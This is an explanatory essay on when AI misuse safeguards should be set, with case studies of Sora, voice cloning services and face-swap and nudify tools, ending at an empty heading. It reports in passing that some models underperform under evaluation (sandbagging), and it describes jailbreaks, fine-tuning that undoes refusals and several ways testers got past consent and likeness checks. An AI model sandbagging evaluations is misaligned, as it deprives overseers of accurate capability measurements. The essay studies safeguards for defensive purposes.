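# Should AI misuse safeguards be set for current capability or for capability expected soon?

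## What misuse safeguards are and why their timing matters

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder for a person to use an AI system to cause harm, such as refusals, content filters, identity checks and account bans. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, defines safeguards more narrowly in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, counting only technical interventions that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. The broader definition also includes measures such as account bans, which need no change to the model.

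Whoever deploys an AI system has to decide how strong its safeguards should be at launch. The system will probably become more capable afterwards, so the deployer can fit the safeguards to what the system can do now or to what it may be able to do in a year. Those capabilities can differ a great deal.

OpenAI faced this choice in December 2024, when it released Sora, a tool that makes short videos from written descriptions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sora is here* (2024) that the clips often showed unrealistic physics and that the tool struggled with complex actions over long durations. It seemed that a convincing version would eventually follow. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Here*, Gregory (2024), head of the human rights organisation WITNESS, wrote that society could still prepare for the danger. Despite the tool's flaws, OpenAI put fairly strict limits on it. Only a small pilot group could make videos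 from uploaded pictures of people, nobody under 18 could use the tool, and clips carried a visible watermark by default. The company planned to widen access to the upload feature as its protections against deepfakes (realistic fake footage of real people) improved.

The successor, Sora 2, arrived less than ten months later. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists more accurate physics, sharper realism and synchronised sound. OpenAI again restricted uploads of people, and added a feature that let users allow others to use their likeness. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some users got round the limits on likenesses within hours of the public launch. OpenAI closed the product in April 2026. The 2024 limits were arguably heavy for the original tool but ordinary for its successor, which shows why it is difficult to decide which level of capability to set safeguards for.

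### The layers, and how quickly each can change

Deployers combine several safeguards because no single one blocks all misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

The innermost layer is in the model itself. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, notes that refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing what it can do. A reworded request, known as a jailbreak, can still get the model to use that ability, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples sometimes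 undoes the refusals.

Deployers use classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or answers and flag or block dangerous ones. The easiest to set up is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, but it adds cost and delay to every request. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to develop, but it is cheaper to run at scale and can stop an answer partway through. Developers also use probes, very small classifiers that examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, rather than the text itself. Probes add almost no delay. They usually need retraining for each new version of the model, though that can be quick.

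A classifier that reads one request at a time will miss a dangerous task that someone has split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts. Monitoring looks for patterns across requests and accounts, sometimes with human reviewers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a recent version of this monitoring for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The monitoring helps these customers spot misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud.

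Access checks determine who can use the system or parts of it. For example, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September 2026. Account enforcement covers warnings, suspensions and bans. The last safeguard is the security of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the deployer's filters or account rules.

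A safeguard's lead time is the time a deployer needs to build it, test it and switch it on. Developers publish few exact figures, so safeguards are sorted by lead time here based partly on how each one works.

| Layer | Possible within about a day | Weeks, months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Change the standing instructions the model receives with each request | Retrain the model and test it again; filter the data and train a new model |
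| Classifiers | Make an existing filter stricter or looser | Develop and test a purpose-trained classifier |
| Monitoring | Send a known pattern to reviewers | Build detection that works across accounts |
| Access checks | Restrict a feature to people already approved | Build an identity-checking system |
| Account enforcement | Suspend an account | Set up a fair appeals process |
| Security of the weights | Withdraw an employee's access | Secure buildings and the hardware supply chain |

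One recent case suggests how long the slower safeguards take. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Amodei left open a longer delay. Six weeks is only a rough guide to how long a better classifier takes, because Anthropic was improving existing classifiers and also working on the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions by itself. Physical security takes even longer: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next edition of the international review, estimate that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

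### Early, prepared and reactive policies

Safeguards take time to build, so choosing how strong to make them also involves choosing when to build them. Under an early policy, the deployer sets safeguards for expected capability and switches them on at launch. Under a prepared policy, the deployer builds and tests them in advance but switches them on only when a stated trigger is met. Under a reactive policy, the deployer builds them after observing dangerous capability or actual misuse.

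Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video tool becomes good enough for fraud eight months after launch, and that a filter that recognises real people's faces takes two months to build and a day to switch on. An early deployer runs the filter from launch, so for eight months it blocks family videos and film projects even though the tool could fool hardly anyone. A prepared deployer has the filter ready, tests the tool every month, and switches the filter on in month seven if the tests detect the approaching change. If they don't, the filter is still off when the fraud begins. A reactive deployer hears from the first victims in month nine and has a filter in month eleven, after three months of exposure, but has built nothing unnecessary and knows by then how people really misuse the tool.

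Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence can lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for good evidence can leave people unprotected.

A prepared policy needs a trigger, usually a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the deployer must have stronger safeguards. For the video tool, the threshold might be reached when viewers mistake a third of its clips for real footage. Large developers set thresholds for graver harms, and a typical rule requires stricter controls if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to change it just before a release.

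The relevant measure at the threshold is uplift, the extra help a system gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools give. A chatbot provides almost no uplift by repeating a paragraph from a public textbook, but it may provide a lot by working out why a novice's laboratory procedure keeps failing, even if every fact it uses is in print.

Safeguards can prevent harm, but they also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or degrades. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask how a virus enters human cells and get a refusal. Because harmful requests are rare, false positives can far outnumber the harmful requests blocked. Suppose a hundred out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches all hundred but also blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks about ten thousand harmless requests, or a hundred for every harmful one. This is a bad tradeoff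 if the tool is too crude to help a criminal, but it may be a very good one if the tool could help one of the people behind the harmful requests cause mass casualties.

### Three meanings of "expected capability"

People who say that safeguards should match expected capability may have quite different events in mind.

"Capability expected soon" may refer to improvement in the same model. A post-release gain is a rise in what a system can do after launch without anyone training a new model from scratch. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists further training, additional tools and more computing power when answering as possible causes. A chatbot that could only describe a cyberattack in March might carry out part of one in June because its maker has connected it to a program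 that runs code. The deployer usually controls such changes and can review the safeguards first. Under the code, a signatory whose deliberate change would materially undermine its earlier case for the model's safety must complete a full new risk assessment before users get the change.

"Capability expected soon" may also mean that of a stronger successor served through the same product, as when Sora 2 took over at sora.com. The user may see the same address and account while using a different model. Age limits, upload rules and bans carry over because they belong to the product, but developers have to redo refusal training and probes, which belong to the model. The code covers this case too. Signatories describe how their models may differ over the next six months and what new safeguards they intend to add. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they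 have built so far.

The remaining possibility is that other makers will release similar tools, which one company's filters can't cover. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, less than a year behind the best closed ones in November 2025. Once a comparable tool is free to download, a deployer's own service adds less to what a wrongdoer can already do, which is an argument for loosening its safeguards. The counterargument in the 2026 edition is that if each release adds only a little risk to what is already available, each can look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially.

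### Not knowing the present and not knowing the future

A deployer may be unsure what its model can do today and what it will be able to do later. These uncertainties are easy to confuse because either can result in a model more dangerous than its safeguards were designed for.

In a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting, scored out of 100, the capability threshold is 60. Testers measure one model at 45, but it would have scored 65 with better prompts and a search tool that users already have, so it was over the threshold at launch. A second model scores 45 however hard the testers try, then reaches 65 six months later after further training. Better elicitation, meaning more effort by testers to bring out the most a model can do, would have caught the problem in the first model. No amount of testing on launch day would have revealed the second model's later score, so its deployer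 needed a forecast or an earlier date for the next test.

Even with careful testing, developers can be unsure what their current models can do, for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark scores often predict real-world behaviour badly, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers acted on this kind of doubt in 2025, when they added protections because their tests could not rule out that models could help with biological weapons.

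The EU code requires signatories to leave a safety margin between the level that triggers safeguards and the level at which the model becomes dangerous. In setting it, they must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and, as a separate item, for evaluations that failed to bring out the model's full ability. They must also allow for the safeguards themselves failing. Company practice can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for explaining how it allows for later enhancements. The framework mentioned a "safety buffer", and the reviewers wanted to know which enhancements and forecasts it was based on.

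The three policies depend on different knowledge. An early policy relies on an accurate forecast. A prepared policy can work despite a poor forecast if the tests are accurate and frequent, since its trigger is measured ability. A reactive policy needs neither forecasts nor tests, but it relies on the deployer noticing misuse, some of which stays hidden.

### Why the form of release matters

This assumes that the deployer can still act after launch. The deployer of a hosted service can, because the model runs on computers it controls and every request passes through them. One change to a filter or an access rule therefore applies to all users at once. But the deployer cannot take back a fake video that is already circulating or instructions that someone has already saved.

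The maker of an open-weight model cannot enforce safeguards on copies that people have downloaded. People run these copies on their own machines, where they can decline updates, delete filters or train the model not to refuse. Websites that distribute the model can take it down, which hinders casual users but not anyone who has already saved a copy. A policy of adding safeguards when a trigger is met therefore fails if that happens six months after release, because the maker can no longer impose them on existing copies. Any protection must be in the weights before the first download, and it must withstand improvements that other people make to the model later.

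## Voice cloning: how fast it improved and when safeguards came

Voice cloning software reads any text aloud in a particular person's voice. People who have lost their speech use it to get their own voice back, and publishers use it for dubbing and audiobooks. Scammers use it to pose as a relative in trouble. The technology is a good test of early, prepared and reactive policies because two companies had much the same ability at about the same time, and one opened it to the public while the other held it back.

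### From twenty minutes of speech to a few seconds

How much recorded speech a tool needs largely determines whose voice it can copy. Twenty minutes of clear speech is easy to find for a politician but not for most private people. A tool that needs only a few seconds could use a voicemail greeting.

*Baidu voice clone*, a 2018 article, reports that Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes of audio to clone a voice in 2016, and that a service from the Canadian start-up Lyrebird needed one minute in 2017. It also describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu that worked best with 100 snippets of up to five seconds each. With only ten snippets, its clones fooled a voice recognition system more than 95% of the time, though this doesn't show that they would fool a person. Lyrebird co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson told Scientific American why so little audio was enough: "Different voices share a lot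 of information". A system already trained on many voices only has to learn what is distinctive about a new one.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia et al., 2018) describes a system of three separately trained parts that copies a voice from seconds of speech.

The speaker encoder learns to tell whether two clips come from the same person. It turns each clip into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding. Training pushes embeddings from the same person close together and those from different people apart, so they come to describe the voice rather than the words. The encoder needs no transcripts and can learn from noisy recordings, so its makers could train it on thousands of speakers.

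The synthesiser turns text and an embedding into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It was trained on many speakers, so it has learned how a change in the embedding should change the speech. The vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound.

To clone a stranger's voice, the user runs a few seconds of it through the encoder and gives the resulting list to the synthesiser. The clone is ready almost at once because the user doesn't have to retrain anything. The same kind of encoder can also check whether two recordings come from one person, which later became useful for safeguards.

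*Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech with State-of-the-art Neural Speaker Embeddings* (2019) cites earlier findings that a cloned voice sounded less like the speaker when that speaker was not in the training data, and often had the wrong accent and lost the speaker's characteristic rhythm. Also in 2019, Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège, published a free program based on Jia and Zhang's method, which let anyone with some technical skill try cloning at home.

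*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (January 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that clones a voice from a three-second recording. VALL-E represents the recording as a sequence of codes and continues the sequence, much as a language model continues a text. The output keeps the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the recording, so a clip from a bad phone line should produce speech that sounds like it came from a bad phone line. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported the first system of this kind to reach human parity.

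The recording needed thus fell from twenty minutes to seconds between 2016 and 2018. Since then its length has hardly mattered, and the improvement has been in quality. Someone who tracked only the length would have thought that progress had stopped five years before the tools became convincing. Longer recordings do still help. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a guide to its current products, explains that under two minutes of audio gives a usable instant clone, but recommends about 30 minutes for the better version, which further trains the model on the recordings.

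### Can listeners tell?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, participants said both were the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they judged whether a voice was real or generated, and they recognised generated voices only about 60% of the time.

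In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) played listeners a mix of real recordings, voice clones, and generated voices that weren't based on a specific person. Listeners judged 62% of the real recordings, 58% of the clones, and 41% of the other generated voices to be human. The clones were therefore nearly as believable as the real recordings, partly because listeners doubted the real recordings so often.

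It's hard to estimate the success rate of a scam call from these numbers. The participants were judging strangers' voices and knew that some might be fake. A mother knows her son's voice much better, but she isn't expecting a fake, and she may be frightened and on a poor line. I don't expect these differences to cancel out exactly, and we can't tell from the experiments which one matters more.

### Two companies with the same ability

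The start-up ElevenLabs announced its public test version on 23 January 2023. In the launch notice, the company advertised cloning from samples "as short as 5 seconds" and mentioned no protection against misuse (ElevenLabs, 2023). One of its investors said in the same notice that the voices were "already indistinguishable from real ones".

Access seems to have opened to everyone the following weekend, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, soon shared clips, including one in which the actor Emma Watson appeared to read from *Mein Kampf*. The Verge's reporters cloned President Biden's voice and used it to announce an invasion of Russia.

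ElevenLabs responded quickly, acknowledging the abuse on the Monday. International Business Times reported that it proposed asking for payment details or identity documents, having users read a set text aloud to prove the voice was theirs, or closing the tool and approving every clone by hand. TechTarget dates the announcement of safeguards to 31 January, eight days after the launch notice. The company limited cloning to paying customers, promised a tool for detecting its own audio and banned abusive accounts. It admitted that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" (PC Gamer, *AI company promises changes*), but argued that it would make users less anonymous.

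This is close to the best a reactive policy can do, and it was possible because adding a paywall only requires changing access settings. The reading test, which addresses the actual problem of cloning someone else's voice, took much longer to reach ordinary users.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with a similar model, Voice Engine, which it had built in late 2022 and used for the preset voices in its own products. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI announced that it would not widely release the model, which could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. A small group of partners could use it if they obtained the speaker's explicit consent, told listeners that the voice was artificial, and did not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

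The company said any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, which would be useful whichever company's tool a fraudster chose.

OpenAI then widened access slowly. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI later offered newer audio models to developers, they could still use only preset voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices in December 2025, but only for eligible customers. As of October 2026, customers still had to apply through OpenAI's sales team before they could clone a voice from a recording. The speaker must read a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice must match the sample. Any developer can create a voice from a written description,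 but OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person.

ElevenLabs meanwhile grew fast. It reported more than a million users by June of its first year (ElevenLabs, 2023) and was later valued at $11 billion (Publishers Weekly, *ElevenLabs, Valued at $11B, Doubles Down on Audiobooks*). It also added many safeguards. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) lists screening for the voices of public figures, automated moderation, tracing, watermarks and a "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script.

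It is unclear how widely that last check applies, because the company's descriptions conflict. According to the product guide, both instant and professional clones go through voice verification. But ElevenLabs' *Instant vs professional voice cloning* says the instant version needs only a less extensive confirmation of rights and consent, and ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions technological verification only for the professional version. The difference matters because a scammer with a short clip would choose the instant version.

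### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, attributed the audio to ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs traced the clip to a user and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

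The tracing that ElevenLabs had promised a year earlier therefore seems to have worked, but only after people had heard the calls. The company also had clear warning, because The Verge's reporters had used its tool to clone the same president's voice in January 2023. A filter for the voices of a few hundred leading politicians would have been a fairly obvious addition before an election year.

After the calls, ElevenLabs introduced such a block. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* soon described how its reporters got around it and cloned Biden's voice. An introductory subscription cost $1 a month, which suggests the paywall would do little to deter a determined fraudster.

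The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, acted within weeks. In February 2024 it made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* recounts. It used an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which already restricted calls with an "artificial" voice, and ruled that a cloned voice counts as one. It later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million.

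These rules apply to people who make the calls and largely do not cover the cloning itself. In March 2025, Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, pointed out that no federal law specifically prohibited cloning a person's voice without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had a rule against impersonating officials and businesses, but it did not cover impersonating private individuals.

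There is also a commercial argument for acting earlier. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, an investor research piece, identifies the main danger to ElevenLabs as a single prominent case of misuse that leads to rules making the whole product slower and more expensive. On that view, a deployer that waits for the first scandal may have to adopt safeguards designed by others.

### Six products and a ticked box

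More than two years after the 4chan episode, Consumer Reports tested how hard it was to clone someone's voice without permission. Its staff tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using products from six companies. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that four of the six failed to take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning.

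Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. They asked users only to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing the audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was hard to fake without first cloning the voice elsewhere. ElevenLabs charged $5, Resemble AI charged $1, and the other four companies charged nothing.

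Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the test was small. Some of the wider assessment also relied on what companies reported about themselves, and some companies didn't reply. These limits matter little for the main result, because one successful attempt is enough to show that a user can get past the box just by ticking it. The test cannot show how many people were abusing the products, or whether other safeguards would have caught them later.

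Consumer Reports followed up with a petition to the FTC (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint accusing Speechify of offering virtually no meaningful protection against fraud. It objected to self-certified consent and the lack of identity checks.

That September, Speechify changed how developers prove that a speaker has consented to voice cloning. Developers had previously supplied the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new method, in which the speaker reads a single-use phrase aloud and Speechify checks both the words and the voice. The company normally gives developers twelve months, but it switched off the old method on 23 September, ten days after the date of the new version. It explained that cloning without checking for consent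 was "a safety liability". The explanation doesn't mention the complaint filed eight weeks before, so it is unclear whether the complaint prompted the change.

### How much fraud?

Nobody has a good figure for losses from cloned voices. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported losses from all scams at a record $15.9 billion, with estimates of the true annual total above $500 billion. Sohail's *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (2026) puts American losses from scams involving AI at close to $1 billion. AI investment scams alone accounted for more than $632 million in 2025, according to Chowdhury's *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (2026), and those can use written messages or fake videos instead of a cloned voice.

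Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. This count misses the many victims who report nothing and those who never realised the voice was a clone, but it may also include calls from human mimics that victims blamed on AI. The figures show that AI-related fraud is a substantial problem, but they can't show whether a given consent check reduced it.

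### What a deployer could have known, and when

| Date | What the tools could do | What safeguards existed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Lyrebird copies a voice from one minute of audio | An ethics page on its website |
| 2018–2019 | Jia and Zhang's method needs seconds, with flaws in accent and rhythm; a free version follows | None that the free program's author could enforce on copies |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI builds Voice Engine, which needs 15 seconds | OpenAI keeps cloning to itself |
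| January 2023 | VALL-E needs three seconds and ElevenLabs five | ElevenLabs opens without limits, then adds a paywall and bans |
| January–March 2024 | A cloned president telephones voters | ElevenLabs blocks some famous voices; the US regulator outlaws such calls; OpenAI limits Voice Engine to partners |
| March 2025 | Six companies sell or give away cloning | Four of them rely on the user's word |
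| December 2025 | OpenAI's custom voices become more natural | OpenAI widens access, but only to eligible customers |
| July–September 2026 | Instant clones are a standard product | ElevenLabs describes live voice matching; Speechify requires spoken consent from developers' speakers |

In 2017 a deployer could already have predicted the kind of misuse voice cloning would bring. dotdev's *Lyrebird* noted at the time that Lyrebird had an ethics page at launch. It was much harder to predict when the misuse would begin. The voice samples needed for cloning were getting shorter very quickly, but a clone with the wrong accent wouldn't fool many relatives, and nothing in the 2018 results showed whether fixing the accent would take two years or ten.

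A policy prepared in advance would have suited those years well. A company could have built a consent check, played its clones to a panel of listeners every few months, and switched the check on when the panel began to have trouble telling clones from real voices. Listening tests are cheap enough to repeat that often.

By January 2023, ElevenLabs was already advertising realistic clones from five seconds of speech. Safeguards based on that capability would have included some check on whose voice a user was copying, and ElevenLabs did not need to forecast anything to see the need for one. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for basing safeguards on expected capability than it may first appear.

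### What earlier checks would have cost

The engineering was probably manageable. The speaker reads a phrase, and the system transcribes the recording to confirm the words and compares two voices. Jia and Zhang had already used a network trained for that sort of comparison in 2018. ElevenLabs thought of the reading test within days of the first abuse. For developers using Speechify, the new method adds one request to the system and a short recording.

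Legitimate users would have faced other burdens. Some would have misread the phrase or recorded it in a noisy room and had to try again. Reading for a minute would be a small inconvenience for each person, though it would add up to nearly 17,000 hours across a million users. Many of ElevenLabs' early users probably never cloned a voice, so they wouldn't have had to read the phrase.

The more serious harm is to people who can't read the phrase aloud. One of OpenAI's partners used audio from a school project video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. A strict spoken check could have excluded her. It would also have blocked the cloned voices of game characters that were popular on 4chan, many of which were presumably harmless. A deployer can let staff approve exceptions for patients, but approving every fan's request by hand would be expensive.

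Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* acknowledges that someone could also get past the check by generating the required phrase with a different cloning tool. A fixed sentence like OpenAI's is easier to prepare in advance than a newly generated one, but a good enough clone can read either. A fraudster who can make that clone, though, has little need for the protected tool. The check mainly stops people who have no other cloning tool, which probably included many people on 4chan in early 2023.

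I think the benefits of a simple spoken check at ElevenLabs' launch, with an exception for patients, would have outweighed the drawbacks. The case for OpenAI's much stricter limits is less clear.

### Did OpenAI's caution change anything?

When OpenAI explained its decision in March 2024, ElevenLabs had been open for fourteen months. Other companies sold voice cloning too, and Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes* show that Google was extending its own "instant custom voice" to new regions in October 2025. A scammer turned away by OpenAI could clone a voice elsewhere for a dollar. Voice Engine would therefore have helped him only a little more, unless it was noticeably better or cheaper than the alternatives.

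Holding back may still have had some effect. OpenAI has a huge user base, and offering cloning in ChatGPT could have tempted people who would never have looked for a specialist tool. Its announcement also gave regulators and customers a concrete list of safeguards to ask for. But there is little sign that rivals copied OpenAI. ElevenLabs had begun blocking politicians' voices in response to the robocall, before OpenAI published its list, and a year later four of the six products still relied on a ticked box.

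Because of OpenAI's caution, people with good uses had to wait or go to a competitor with weaker checks. But it also meant OpenAI could still add a consent check before its first outside customer cloned a voice, while ElevenLabs had to add each protection to a service that people were already using and abusing.

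## Face swaps and nude-image tools: how fast they improved and when safeguards came

Face-swapping software puts one person's face onto another person's body in a picture or video. Film-makers use it to make actors look younger, and the 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used it to hide the identities of people fleeing persecution. Nude-image tools, or nudify apps, turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, and they have few legitimate uses. Over time, both kinds of tool needed far less material from the target, as voice cloning did. But people were already misusing them when the results were crude, so rising quality explains only some of the harm.

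### Hundreds of pictures for each face

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The method behind them uses two kinds of neural network. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that list.

The software trains one encoder on pictures of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder handles both faces, it mostly captures what varies in both sets of pictures, such as head angle, expression and lighting. Each decoder learns to add one person's features. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame showing the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

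The decoder learned a face only from pictures of that face, so a user typically needed hundreds or thousands of them, from many angles, and then hours or days of training on a good graphics card. The user had to start again for each new target. This was feasible for an actress with hours of footage online, but much harder for a colleague or a neighbour. FakeApp, a free program from January 2018, had a simple interface that let people use the method without knowing how to program, but they still needed the pictures and the training time.

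Reddit banned the deepfakes forum, which had about 90,000 members, in February 2018, within about three months of the first press reports. Twitter and Pornhub banned sexual deepfake videos at around the same time. Some of the forum's users moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, cite researchers who counted 43,000 such videos of 3,800 people on the site at its peak in 2023. It closed in 2025, after a company it depended on stopped serving it. The 2018 bans probably kept the videos away from casual viewers, but they did little to stop committed users.

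### DeepNude and its copies

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which turned one picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about half a minute. Its maker had trained it on thousands of nude pictures, so it could fill in a plausible body without any training on the woman herself. The results were often poor, particularly if the woman was wearing a lot of clothing. The full version cost $50 and stamped its pictures as fake, but users could easily remove the stamp.

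The technology site Motherboard reported on the program on 26 June. The programmer withdrew it the next day, saying too many people would misuse it. But buyers kept their copies, and other people rebuilt the program and posted the code. GitHub, a code-sharing site, took down several versions in July. Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company, reported that the programmer had also sold the rights to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. A year later Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, found a service on the messaging app Telegram that seemed to use a version of DeepNude. The service's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

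The reaction to DeepNude could hardly have been faster, but it still came too late. Choosing between early and later safeguards is unusually easy in this case, because the app had almost no harmless uses to protect and its crude pictures could already humiliate someone.

### From one photo to live video

Newer face-swapping methods don't need to be trained on each target. They use a face recognition network, trained on a very large number of faces, to turn a picture into a list of numbers describing whose face it is. Another network, also trained in advance on many people, draws a face that fits this description, keeping the expression and angle of the original frame. The tool's maker does the expensive training once, and the user only supplies a photo. Voice cloning divides the work in much the same way.

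By 2020, researchers had published face-swap methods that needed only one picture of a person and no training on that person's face. A free program called roop made one of these methods popular in 2023. Its makers advertised that it needed one picture and no training.

Tools that need only one photo removed the main practical barrier, because nearly everyone has at least one online. *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes nudify apps that produce photorealistic results from a single social media picture. Benjamin Shultz, who researches deepfake abuse, says an ordinary headshot or holiday snap is enough and the result takes seconds. The victims changed as a result. In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo reported that boys they knew had made and shared fake nudes of them. The 2017 method would have been too slow and demanding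 for most teenagers.

The open image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, included a filter for sexual pictures, and roop refused to process nudity. Users could remove these checks because the code ran on their own computers, and versions without them soon circulated. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) summarises research by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, who found many downloadable models that people had adapted from open image generators to depict specific people without their consent. Civitai, one of the main sites sharing such models, banned those depicting real people in May 2025, nearly three years after Stable Diffusion came out.

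Live face swapping from one photo reached a wide audience in August 2024, when a free program called Deep-Live-Cam became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. Earlier programs could swap faces live, but they worked best with a model trained on the target.

The best-known video-call fraud happened before that, in January 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and went on to transfer HK$200 million (about $25 million). The Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand from public footage, although people often describe it as a live face swap. If so, the fraudsters needed only believable footage, cloned voices and a meeting in which the fake colleagues didn't have to answer many questions, and a company watching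 for live face swaps as its warning sign would have missed the danger.

By 2025, users of general image and video generators could change a photo by typing a sentence. They no longer needed special software or a powerful computer, because the generators ran on the deployers' computers. This gave deployers much more control than the makers of roop had.

| Period | What a user needed | Main safeguards at the time |
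|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Hundreds of pictures of each target and long training | Large websites ban the videos |
| 2019 | One picture and a $50 program, for crude fake nudes | The maker withdraws DeepNude, but copies spread |
| 2022–2023 | One picture and a free program, for face swaps | Filters that users can remove |
| 2024 | One picture, for live video | Much the same filters |
| 2025–2026 | One picture and a typed request to an online service | Whatever the deployer has chosen, from consent checks to very little |

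### Consent checks in Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app, built on its Sora 2 video generator, in September 2025 and used its control over requests to require consent for the use of a person's likeness. To opt in, users recorded a short video of themselves moving their head and reading out numbers. They could then choose who could use their likeness, see the videos that included it and withdraw permission later. OpenAI blocked depictions of living public figures made without this consent.

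Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, reported that it had got past the identity check within a day using public footage of well-known people. The rules allowed videos of "historical figures", and users made many of dead celebrities, some of them degrading. In mid-October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased people ask for the same. A few days later, after the actor Bryan Cranston complained that his voice and likeness had appeared without his agreement, OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA announced stronger protections. OpenAI had also given users more detailed control over what others could make their likeness do.

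OpenAI built the main safeguard in advance and corrected it within about three weeks. The corrections would have been hard to plan from forecasts of video quality alone, because OpenAI knew that its tool could produce a convincing Martin Luther King. It had apparently misjudged how people would use his likeness and how his family would feel about it.

### The Grok images

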